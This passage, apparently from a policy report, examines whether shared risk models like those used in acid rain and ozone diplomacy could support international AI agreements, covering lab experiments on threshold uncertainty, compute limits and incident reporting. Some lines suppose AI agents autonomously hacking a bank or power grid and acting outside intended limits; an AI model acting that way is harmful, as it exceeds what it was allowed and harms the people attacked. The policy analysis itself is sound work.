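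Monitoring data exist but often belong to companies. One study described in the method paper by Murray and colleagues drew on data from Google's security teams covering more than 12,000 real incidents. Nobody inspects the companies' databases the way EMEP's experts inspected its monitoring stations.

### Why no model can divide the risk among countries

An AI-assisted attack can involve at least three countries: developers in one build the system, criminals in a second use it, and the victims are in a third. The cyber models do not include any of these countries. They start from a benchmark score, which is the same wherever the developers live, and estimate damage from all attacks of a given type. A delegate from country B therefore could not use them to find out how much of B's risk comes from developers in country A.

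Adding countries to the model would require data that hardly exist. Databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's contribution to an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Investigators also find it hard to tell how much of an attack was carried out by AI and how much by people. Chin notes that when several AI systems interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one of them.

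Better records would not solve the whole problem, because attackers can switch systems. Suppose all the damage in the invented example falls on country B, and developers in A and C offer equally capable AI. Damage is 240 million a year if either system is available, and 100 million if neither is. If only one country withdraws its system, the criminals use the other's and B is no better off. If both withdraw, damage falls by 140 million. A's contribution is therefore zero or 140 million, depending on what C does. The parties could agree to hold each responsible for 70 million, but that split would be a negotiated rule rather than a measurement.

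The source-receptor matrix used in acid rain diplomacy could rely on fixed coefficients because a cut in British sulphur emissions helped Norway whatever Germany did. An AI risk model can't use fixed coefficients in the same way when one country's AI can replace another's, because the effect of one country's restraint then depends on what other countries do.

A model could estimate what A adds to the AI already available. If criminals succeeded only 7% of the time with C's system, damage without A's system would be 210 million, and A's system would account for the remaining 30 million. Several companies already judge their systems similarly, by comparing them with what attackers can get elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal, since each new system is only slightly more dangerous than the last. In a treaty, this method would also reduce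 the leading country's responsibility whenever another country caught up, even if the leader's systems were as dangerous as before.

### The 2026 workshop

Researchers behind both methods brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to discuss the obstacles to progress in the field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Three of the lead writers had developed one or other of the methods, so they had a stake in further work on them, but the report openly describes the methods' weaknesses.

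The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. A model that is good at detecting whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be poor at comparing safeguards. Researchers can also check results by comparing models built on different assumptions. If the models give very different figures for annual damage but rank the same safeguard first, governments can have some confidence in the ranking. Where the results differ, researchers can see which assumptions matter. This approach is closer to how the ozone experts worked at Würzburg than to the acid rain talks, where one model became official. But the Würzburg models all missed the ozone hole, and AI risk models that share benchmarks and experts could also fail together.

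More fundamentally, AI risk models can't be checked against outcomes, as an insurer checks a flood model against past floods, because the AI catastrophes that worry governments have not happened. The workshop report suggests testing parts of a model instead. Researchers could give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much it improves their performance, and compare the result with what the experts had predicted. Modellers can also vary each assumption to see whether the conclusions hold, though a model that passes this test may still be wrong.

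This lack of outcomes is also a reason for caution about simulated experts. They are cheap and always available, but their estimates come from the same kind of technology whose risk is being assessed. Policymakers may trust them less than human experts even if their forecasts are equally good.

The participants suspected that many current estimates are lower bounds, because modellers can cover only a small part of what might go wrong. The nine cyber scenarios omit many other attacks, including types that nobody has thought of. An estimate for a single scenario can still be too high, for instance if it ignores improvements in defences. A lower bound may be enough for choosing between safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe.

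The experts did not agree on how often modellers should revise their work, but generally thought they should do so after certain events as well as on a regular schedule. Such events include the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, and evidence that an important assumption no longer holds. Modellers would need to keep a list of their assumptions and the evidence for each, so that they could tell which ones an event had undermined. The experts doubted that the field has enough money to keep its models up to date.

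Many supported tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and only trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and numbers. A detailed model of how to attack a power grid would also help someone planning an attack. However, tiered disclosure means fewer people can check the work, and some governments would probably have to accept results from a model they could not examine. Western governments accepted Soviet pollution figures in the same way, but they had a second model for comparison.

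Participants also wanted to separate the people who build risk models from those who audit them. Some argued that AI companies should have to produce at least a basic model of the risks from their own systems, which outside evaluators could then challenge with independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit it. RAINS would not have met a strict version of this rule, since IIASA analysed the uncertainty of its own model, although IIASA had no product whose sale depended on the results.

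## What made shared models work: the cases and the experiments compared

Comparing the environmental and seabed talks helps show what negotiators needed from a shared model and what they could do without.

| Talks | Who built the model | Who supplied the data | What it calculated | Could measurements check it? | Affordable remedies? | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed payments, 1979 | MIT | Mostly sources outside the main mining consortia | A mine's return under proposed terms | No, since nobody had run such a mine | Not applicable | Payment terms for future mines |
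| US and Canada, 1980–1982 | Joint work groups, with no single model | Existing research in both countries | Emissions, costs and deposition, but not the number of acid lakes | Largely, except for the lakes | Yes, at high cost to the Midwest | Nothing until 1991 |
| Helsinki, 1985 | EMEP centres in Oslo and Moscow | Governments | Sulphur crossing borders | Yes | Yes, for most countries | A flat 30% cut in sulphur |
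| Montreal, 1987 | Separate groups in the US, Belgium and Norway | US scenarios of future emissions | Chlorine build-up and ozone loss | Not adequately | Partly, with substitutes still to come | A freeze, then a 50% cut in CFCs |
| London and Copenhagen, 1990–1992 | Several groups, with panels reviewing the results | Researchers and companies | Future chlorine, and how soon industry could stop | Yes for chlorine | Yes, in nearly every use | A CFC phase-out by 2000, then by 1996 |
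| Oslo, 1994 | IIASA, using EMEP's sulphur matrix | Governments, except for costs | The cheapest national cuts for an ecological target | Yes for deposition, only partly for damage and costs | Yes, but a heavy burden in the East | Unequal ceilings, some weaker than the model's |
| Gothenburg, 1999 | As for Oslo | As for Oslo | The same for four pollutants | As for Oslo | Yes, by the model's estimates | Ceilings, furthest from the model for ammonia |

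In all the successful pollution talks, industry could already make the cuts at an affordable cost or expected to be able to within a few years. That can't fully explain their success, because American power stations could have bought the same equipment as West German ones, but Midwestern members of Congress opposed the cost.

The US-Canada work groups had the most joint authorship, but theirs was the case that failed, so joint authorship does not distinguish the successes from the failure. In the Oslo, Montreal and seabed talks, delegates could ask for calculations of their own proposals and dispute the inputs. To do that well, they need expertise in their own countries. *European air pollution assessments* (2008), which examines the EU's use of the Air Convention's science, concludes that each country needs a broad scientific base of its own to follow the analyses.

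Checks against measurements mattered less than one might expect, since delegates relied on the ozone models of 1987 and the seabed model without them.

The cases in the table are too similar to prove any of this. Five of the seven come from two treaty systems that involve many of the same governments, and only one, the US-Canada talks, is a failure. Anything specific to those talks, including the change of president, could explain why they failed.

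The Gothenburg Protocol allows a more controlled comparison, because the model, the governments and the year were the same for all four pollutants. The EU followed the RAINS scenario closely on sulphur and much less closely on ammonia, although the cheapest plan included both cuts. The modelling procedure and the total cost don't explain this difference well, and reluctance to regulate farmers is a likelier reason.

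### The veil of uncertainty

Better information can also make agreement harder. Parties who don't know whether a rule will help or hurt them have to judge it by its average effect, so they may accept a rule that is good for the group. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) traces this idea, the "veil of uncertainty", to a 1985 book by Brennan and Buchanan. Young used it in 1994 to argue that agreements are easier to reach when participants don't know how the gains and losses will be distributed.

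Suppose one of two countries would gain 30 million from a treaty and the other would lose 10 million. If each thinks it has an even chance of being the winner, each expects to gain 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 million, and both sign. If a model shows which country would lose before they sign, that country will refuse unless the winner pays it at least 10 million.

RAINS similarly removed countries' uncertainty about their own interests by giving every delegation an estimate of what its country would pay. Several governments then obtained later deadlines or looser ceilings than the cheapest plan implied. But that uncertainty was already small, since Norway and Britain had known since the 1970s which way the wind carried their sulphur. The seabed delegates knew much less about their future gains, and MIT's model left most of them uncertain because nobody could say which of its metal prices would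 prove right.

Fernandez and Rodrik reached the opposite conclusion in a 1991 study of trade reform, which Finus and Pintassilgo also discuss. They found a bias towards the status quo when nobody can identify the winners and losers beforehand. In an invented vote among ten countries, four know that they will each gain 5 million from a reform. Of the other six, two will gain 5 million each and four will lose 4 million each, but nobody knows which. Each of the six expects to lose (4 × 4 − 2 × 5) ÷ 6 = 1 million, so the reform fails by six votes to four, although six countries would have gained from it.

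If all ten voters had been equally ignorant, each would have expected to gain 1.4 million, and all would have voted for the reform. With complete information, they would have passed it by six votes to four. A model that identifies only some of the winners can therefore do more harm than a complete model or no model at all.

### Learning before or after signing

Countries can also stay out of an environmental treaty and still benefit from other countries' cuts. In the model that Finus and Pintassilgo use, each country's payoff is

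Bᵢ(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) − Cᵢ(qᵢ)

where each q is one country's cut, Bᵢ is country i's benefit from everyone's cuts, and Cᵢ is the cost of its own. Countries first decide whether to join and then how much to cut. Members choose the cuts that are best for the members together, while each outsider considers only itself. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

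Under "full learning", countries find out the true benefits before they decide whether to join. Under "partial learning", they find out after joining but before setting their cuts. Under "no learning", they make both decisions without knowing the benefits. Several earlier papers had concluded that learning makes the outcome worse, which is surprising because a single decision-maker can always ignore information and so can't lose by having it.

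An invented example produces the same result. Twenty countries can each make one cut, which costs 10 million. Each cut benefits every country by either 1.1 million or 5.5 million, with equal probability. If the benefit is 1.1 million, a group of countries gains from cutting only if it has at least ten members (10 × 1.1 = 11). A group of ten is stable, because if one left, the other nine would stop cutting. If the benefit is 5.5 million, two members are enough, and the other eighteen countries do better by staying out. Countries that know only the average benefit, 3.3 million, form a group of four.

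| What countries know before joining | Members | Total net gain for all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is low | 10 | 10 × (20 × 1.1 − 10) = 120 million |
| The benefit is high | 2 | 2 × (20 × 5.5 − 10) = 200 million |
| Only the average benefit | 4 | 4 × (20 × 3.3 − 10) = 224 million on average |

Learning raises average membership from four to six but lowers the average gain from 224 million to 160 million. The agreement shrinks when cuts are most valuable, because a few countries will then make the cuts without the rest.

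Finus and Pintassilgo consider such results unusual. Information helps countries choose suitable cuts, but it also changes how members and outsiders react to each other and reveals who gains most. These effects can outweigh the benefit of better choices. Payments can reverse the harm, because a country that gains a lot can pay one that gains little to join. Sufficiently risk-averse governments may do better by waiting until they know more.

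The ozone treaty fits the argument about payments because it had the Multilateral Fund. The Oslo Protocol had no such fund, and reluctant governments got looser emission ceilings instead. The ozone treaty also resembles partial learning, because its parties joined first and tightened the schedules as the assessment panels reported. In the simplest models, joining before learning is seldom the best order, but those models leave out the ban on trade with countries outside the treaty.

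Research on economic policy gives a reason to prefer one shared model to several rival ones. Finus and Pintassilgo cite Frankel and Rockett's 1988 argument that governments that coordinate while believing in different models can end up worse off than if they had not coordinated. Others thought this too pessimistic, because Frankel and Rockett judged choices made under uncertainty by a model that later proved correct. Sharing a model avoids conflicting beliefs, but everyone may then make the same error, as the ozone negotiators did in 1987.

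### Laboratory games with a dangerous threshold

Negotiators may also be unsure how much they must do to avoid a disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on this with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player received €11 to spend on chips, and could buy up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Players also received €20 that they could not spend on chips. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

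Ten groups played each of four versions. In the simplest, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, and eight groups succeeded. The other two groups each failed because one player bought far less than promised. When the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

In the remaining versions, a computerised wheel picked the threshold afterwards, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. None of these twenty groups avoided the loss. They proposed higher targets than the other groups, about 167 chips on average, but then bought fewer than 80.

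The players' incentives explain the collapse. With a known threshold, a player whose group is one chip short can save €15 by spending €1. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. The ten players together get back €2, so the group gains from each chip even though the buyer loses money on it.

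A narrower range makes each chip count for more. Buying one is worthwhile if

15 ÷ width of the range + 0.05 ≥ 1

so the range can be at most 15 ÷ 0.95 = 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction in a study with 500 students. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups bought enough to be completely safe, and the others had at least a 30% chance. With 140 to 160, every group failed. The results for a known threshold and for the widest range match those of 2012 exactly, so these may be the same groups and not a new test.

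Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, used a longer game. Players in groups of six received €40 each and could contribute over ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120, and others knew only that it lay between €0 and €240 with equal odds. The remaining groups did not know the odds either, because a student in another room had chosen them without being told why.

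All ten groups with a known threshold reached €120, but only two of the groups with known odds did, and none of those with unknown odds. This comparison is a little unfair to the groups with known odds, because their best plan was to contribute €100 and accept a 46% chance of success. On average they came close to this, contributing €101. Where the threshold was uncertain, generous contributions in the first round predicted later contributions better than the groups' stated targets did.

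### What later experiments found

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated this longer game with 240 people at an Australian university and again found that uncertainty reduced success. In two further versions, players learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised later contributions, and seven of ten groups reached $120, compared with three of the groups that got no such warning. With so few groups, that difference could be due to chance. Narrowing it only to between $84 and $156 had no clear effect.

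In a newer experiment, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and also varied how much the group had to give up (*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*). When reaching the threshold took three quarters of their money, many groups failed even though they knew where it was.

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, nearly repeated the chip game in Vienna, using a design registered in advance. They found no significant effect of uncertainty when the group's contributions were added up. They also tried a "weakest link" version, in which every member had to reach the threshold. Uncertainty was disastrous in that version because the few players who gave little or nothing ruined the result for everyone else.

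| Experiment | Groups in each version | Success with a known threshold | Success with an uncertain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012 | 10 groups of 10 | 80% | 0% |
| Dannenberg and colleagues | 10 groups of 6 | 100% | 20% with known odds, 0% with unknown odds |
| Carlsson and colleagues, contributions added up | 10 groups of 10 | 60% | 50% |
| Carlsson and colleagues, weakest link | 10 groups of 10 | 90% | 15% |
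| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025 | 10 groups of 6 | 90% | 30% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, half the players' money needed | 25 groups of 5 | 100% | 80% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, three quarters needed | 25 groups of 5 | 64% | 28% |

*The last column covers the widest range in each experiment. It gives the share of groups that avoided the loss for Barrett and Dannenberg, the average chance of avoiding it for Carlsson and colleagues, and the share that reached the middle of the range for the others.*

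Carlsson and colleagues can't fully explain why their result differs from the earlier one. Their players mostly kept their pledges, whereas 82% of Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed less than they had pledged when only the threshold was uncertain. The Magdeburg students had also played five practice rounds, in which they could learn to distrust each other. The expensive chips also cost only €0.50 in Vienna. By the formula above, players should then tolerate a range of 15 ÷ 0.45 = 33 chips, so the theory predicts that groups would succeed with a range of 140 to 160, as they did in Vienna. It still predicts failure with a range of 100 to 200, but the Vienna groups did much better than that.

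Uncertainty about the threshold therefore makes cooperation harder in most of these games, but cooperation need not collapse completely. It is less clear whether unknown odds harm cooperation more than known odds do, and *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites studies on both sides.

Acid rain damage spreads gradually from the most sensitive lakes and soils to others, so negotiators did not face a single threshold beyond which disaster would follow. Critical loads still gave them numbers to aim for, and they used the central estimates despite wide margins of error. If people coordinate more easily on a number they believe to be exact, the model may have been useful partly because its uncertainty was understated. That would add to Patt's complaint that critical loads looked more objective than they were.

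The ozone negotiators reached agreement without knowing a safe level of emissions, which Barrett and Dannenberg credit to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. If a country loses more from those restrictions than it gains by leaving the cuts to others, it will want to join as long as the others do. Governments can use a penalty they design themselves in place of a natural threshold that scientists can't locate.

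The players in these games also differed from governments because they had equal amounts of money, equal losses at stake, and no voters or industries to answer to.

### Did the models bring about the agreements?

Governments that already want a deal have good reason to adopt a shared model, because they need some way to settle the details. The model and the treaty would then appear together even if the model had changed nothing. The US-Canada talks fit this explanation, since the US government lost interest in emission cuts before the joint science stalled. The ozone treaty's first phase-out date also fits, since the European Community and the United States had backed it before the panels reported.

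If a model mattered, governments should have changed their positions after seeing its results. The controls on CFC-113 pass this test, because most delegations accepted a freeze within weeks of the Würzburg comparison. The larger sulphur cuts that Norway and Italy accepted at Oslo are weaker evidence because they have other possible explanations.

EMEP provides better evidence against reverse causation. It began in 1977, when several participating governments opposed any limits, so their wish for a deal can't explain it. But the Nordic governments, which did want limits, helped pay for it, and West Germany changed sides because of its dying forests.

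If a model shaped a treaty, the treaty should also follow it where the results are unwelcome. A government that uses a model only to justify a decision it has already made will accept convenient figures and reject the rest. At Gothenburg, the Netherlands and Sweden, which had long favoured emission cuts, accepted the scenario's sulphur figures, while France did not. This is what one would expect if countries' willingness to cut emissions came before the model, though Italy went further than the scenario required.

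Comparing talks that used a model with talks that didn't would help if they were otherwise alike. The Helsinki and Oslo talks come closest, but the Cold War ended between them, and the EC directive of 1988 may account for some of the difference in how governments divided the cuts. Even if the model were proven to have shaped the treaty, Aakvik and Tjøtta's later result would leave the treaty's effect on pollution in doubt.

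There is therefore stronger evidence that shared science influenced which chemicals a treaty covered, and perhaps how governments divided the cuts, than that it led them to agree at all. Delegates' instructions from before and after each set of results would be better evidence than the published histories, many of them by people who built the models or ran the talks.

Laboratory games avoid reverse causation because the experimenter decides which groups get which information. But the players in these games had no reason to doubt the source of that information. A closer test, which none of these experiments ran, would give each group of players with conflicting interests either a shared model they could dispute, rival models, or no model, and then compare the agreements the groups reached.

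## Which AI agreements a shared risk model would help or hinder

How much governments need a shared risk model depends on what they want to agree on. Some AI agreements require little more than a common form for reporting incidents. Others would require estimates that nobody can yet make, such as each country's share of the world's AI risk.

### Current proposals and positions

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists elements including common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced AI, and help for countries that can't do this alone. The next day,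 he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to lead most of the work.

US President Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposes. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes the word as "robust". The wording matters because a government that rejects only globalist rules might still accept a narrow deal with China. Chinese president Xi Jinping called for cooperation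 on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that the United States and China worry about the same AI risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), names four: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. But such a protocol would not require either government to restrain its own companies very much, and the article was promoting a report that recommends a compact on the same four risks.

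Other governments have gone further in written statements. In September, 22 leaders and ministers, none of them American or Chinese, endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It proposes exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two weeks later, French president Emmanuel Macron put the numbers at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) reported on it in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

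The proposals fall into four kinds of agreement, which need very different things from a model.

| Agreement | What a shared model would have to calculate | Who holds the data | Are present methods good enough? | Would a simple rule do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | How close each incident came to serious harm | Companies, victims, security agencies | Yes, for rough grading | Yes, to begin with |
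| Common tests and thresholds | The damage that a test result implies | Companies and government testing institutes | For some comparisons, but not for declaring a system safe | For the tests, yes; for thresholds, only partly |
| Limits or halts | The risk at each scale of training, and how it changes as methods improve | Companies, chip makers, intelligence agencies | Not for the risk | Yes, if governments already want a limit |
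| Unequal duties and payments | Each country's share of the risk, the costs and the benefits | Companies, tax and statistics offices | Not for the risk, but possibly for the cost of a levy | Yes, for most payments |

### Sharing incident reports

Governments can share incident reports without a shared risk model. They have to agree on what counts as an incident, how soon companies must report it and who receives the report. The signatories of the Paris Call committed themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. However, they only recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and they set no deadline for reports.

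The GCSP article suggests a more definite rule. Companies would have about 72 hours, roughly the deadline in a New York law, to report the theft of a trained AI system, the failure of a biological safeguard, a harmful cyberattack that a system carried out on its own, or behaviour outside intended limits. Governments could adopt most of this list now, but they would have to narrow the last item, which is the vaguest and could include almost any software bug.

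In Barbados, Guterres also asked for more openness about near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A risk model is more useful for near misses because they cause no measurable damage. Suppose an AI agent gets past three of the four barriers that protect a power grid. If the last barrier fails one time in ten and a successful attack would cost 500 million, the expected loss is 50 million. A completed attack that costs a shop 5 million matters less, but a rule based on actual damage would rank it higher.

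Rough figures are enough for this kind of grading. Even if the last barrier failed only one time in fifty, the expected loss would be 10 million, still twice the shop's. Requiring companies to report any case in which two or more safeguards fail would be cruder, but it would catch the same near miss without a model.

Incident reports could later supply some of the data that AI risk models lack. EMEP began tracking sulphur eight years before governments agreed on any limit, so its results were ready when governments needed them. But a company has less reason to report honestly if each report raises the estimated risk of its own systems and so tightens the rules it must follow. Governments could reduce this problem by punishing the concealment of an incident more heavily than the incident itself, and by not using individual reports to calculate each party's duties.

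### Common tests and risk thresholds

Countries can run the same tests without agreeing on how dangerous a given score is. Under the Paris Call, signatories would build a common evaluation framework, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Guterres argues in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), that "safety travels with the technology" when countries align their tests and measures of risk. Countries that can't afford to develop their own tests would gain most.

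American policy leaves some room for this. According to GCSP, an executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to advanced systems before release. The order rejects compulsory licensing, but American testers could still compare methods with foreign testers, since that requires no licence.

A risk threshold is harder, because governments have to decide what a result means. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the proposals and describe testing as an immature science in which slightly rewording a question can significantly change the result. They also discuss Righetti's argument that failing a test of dangerous abilities is more informative than passing it. An AI system that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone make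 a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still be of little use to a beginner.

Righetti wants tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers that a system is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether it would let non-experts make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil's treaty proposals would instead make developers produce evidence that their systems are safe. The same ambiguous score would allow a release under Righetti's approach and block it under theirs. A better shared model would make fewer scores ambiguous but would not eliminate them, so governments have to settle who bears the burden of proof before a model can help them much.

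The accuracy they need also depends on what happens when a system crosses the threshold. Suppose a harm would cost 100 billion, and a halt costing 10 billion would certainly prevent it. The halt is worth the money if the chance of the harm is above 10%. An emergency meeting of governments costs only 1 million but has, say, a one in ten chance of leading to prevention. Leaving aside the cost of whatever the meeting decides, it is worthwhile if the chance of the harm is above

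1 million ÷ (0.1 × 100 billion) = 0.01%

If the modellers can say only that the chance is between 1% and 30%, governments should clearly meet, but they can't tell whether to order the halt. Present methods may therefore be good enough for the institution the 22 leaders proposed, which would bring states together when a system crosses a threshold. These methods are too weak for a rule that automatically stops a company's work based on estimated damage.

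### Limits and halts on development

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The agreement would also ban research on better training algorithms that would bring superintelligence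 closer.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Other treaty proposals in the review by Scholefield and colleagues set their first thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Some of this variation reflects different aims, because most of the proposals would regulate training above the threshold instead of banning it.

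No present risk model could narrow that range much. A simpler calculation could help governments update a limit once they have chosen it. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After two years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a system as capable as one that needs 4 × 10²⁴ today, about what DeepSeek-R1 used. To keep capping ability at the same level, the parties would have to halve the limit every year.

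Researchers can estimate that rate by comparing how much computing different methods need to reach the same test score. Negotiators could then use the rate much as ozone negotiators used chlorine loading, as a measure that is easier to agree on than the harm itself. The estimate would still depend on which tests the researchers used. Experts also disagree about whether to count computing used after the main training run, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

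A risk model might matter more for deciding whether to halt at all. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They argue that a more precise estimate would not change the decision, because governments impose strict controls on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. This is persuasive if 10% is roughly right. But a government whose advisers put the chance at one in a million would disagree, and the methods used for ransomware can't settle a disagreement about something that has never happened.

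Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead. Above a computing threshold, independent auditors would examine a developer's systems, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Governments might sign this more readily than a flat ban, since it prohibits nothing in advance. But it depends far more than a ban on a shared risk model, because the institutes would have to justify every pause. Without an agreed meaning of "unacceptable", American and Chinese institutes could draw opposite conclusions from the same audit. A list of failures that automatically trigger a pause, such as leaving a copy of the system unsecured, would be cruder but harder to dispute.

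A limit also has to cover enough countries. In September, Guterres warned that pauses would not work if isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

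Some people inside the industry are pressing for a slowdown. In July, Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown, but those of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Express Tribune. A company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors whatever the risk estimate is.

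### Unequal duties, compensation and shared benefits

The fourth kind of agreement gives some countries heavier duties than others, or pays some of them to take part. An ideal model would calculate how much each country adds to the risk, what each would lose from a restriction, and who would gain from safer AI. Since current risk models can't divide responsibility among countries, governments would have to negotiate a formula instead.

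Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Suppose it needs $3 billion a year. If countries paid in proportion to their share of computing power in the largest known AI clusters in 2025, the United States would pay $2.25 billion and China $450 million. If they paid in proportion to the number of notable AI models their institutions produced that year, the United States would pay about $1.65 billion and China about $980 million. Each government can see which formula would cost it less, and a better estimate of AI risk would not help decide which is fairer.

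An economic model like MIT's for seabed mining could help delegates set the terms of an agreement by showing how a levy on AI revenue would affect a profitable developer and one that is still losing money. Unlike the seabed miners, AI companies already have sales and costs to measure, although they may not want to share the figures. Delegates could test each levy under high and low forecasts without first agreeing how dangerous AI is.

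Participants at the Barbados summit also suggested that governments, businesses and charities create regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua. Guaranteeing each country a minimum amount would be a simple rule, and engineers could estimate its cost without a risk model. MIRI's draft would offer access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join, with economic sanctions in reserve. Macron wants to make market access depend on accepting the Paris principles. Both proposals resemble the ozone treaty's trade restrictions.

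Compensation after an attack needs even less modelling. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the summit that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, allAfrica reports. A court or tribunal would need access to the company's records and evidence of which system carried out the attack and what the bank lost, but it would not need a forecast of all such attacks.

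### How a shared model could get in the way

A government that opposes limits can ask for a better model first, as American opponents of acid rain controls asked for more research. Waiting could be more harmful with AI. At the pace of progress that the UN panel cited, AI systems could handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long at the end of a two-year modelling project as at the start. The best response is to adopt simple rules at once, as governments did at Helsinki and Montreal, and revise them later using the model. The agreement should also set a date for each rule to take effect, whether or not the model is ready.

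Modellers can avoid false precision by publishing the full range of their estimates, and delegates can avoid it by relying only on conclusions that hold across that range. But delegates who admit the uncertainty may lose a useful target, because players in most of the laboratory games cooperated better when they knew an exact threshold. Delegates can still set an exact target if they state openly that they chose it. For example, they could agree on a limit of 10²⁴ operations even though nobody knows how dangerous it would be to exceed it.

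Secrecy may be the most serious obstacle to a model that includes both the United States and China. Companies keep their test results from competitors, and governments keep their intelligence secret. Days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the United States moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in several countries, according to Business Standard. Neither government is likely to open its best systems to the other's experts.

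Countries might still be able to share results without sharing the systems, much as the Soviet Union gave Western governments its own calculation of the sulphur crossing its border. Every testing institute could first try the common methods on the same freely downloadable model, and each country could then test its own companies' AI. If one institute's trial scores were far from the rest, the other institutes would have good reason to doubt its reports on secret systems. This check would catch incompetence more easily than lying, since an institute could be honest in the trial and dishonest later. The confidential whistleblower channels that the Paris signatories promised would help expose such dishonesty.

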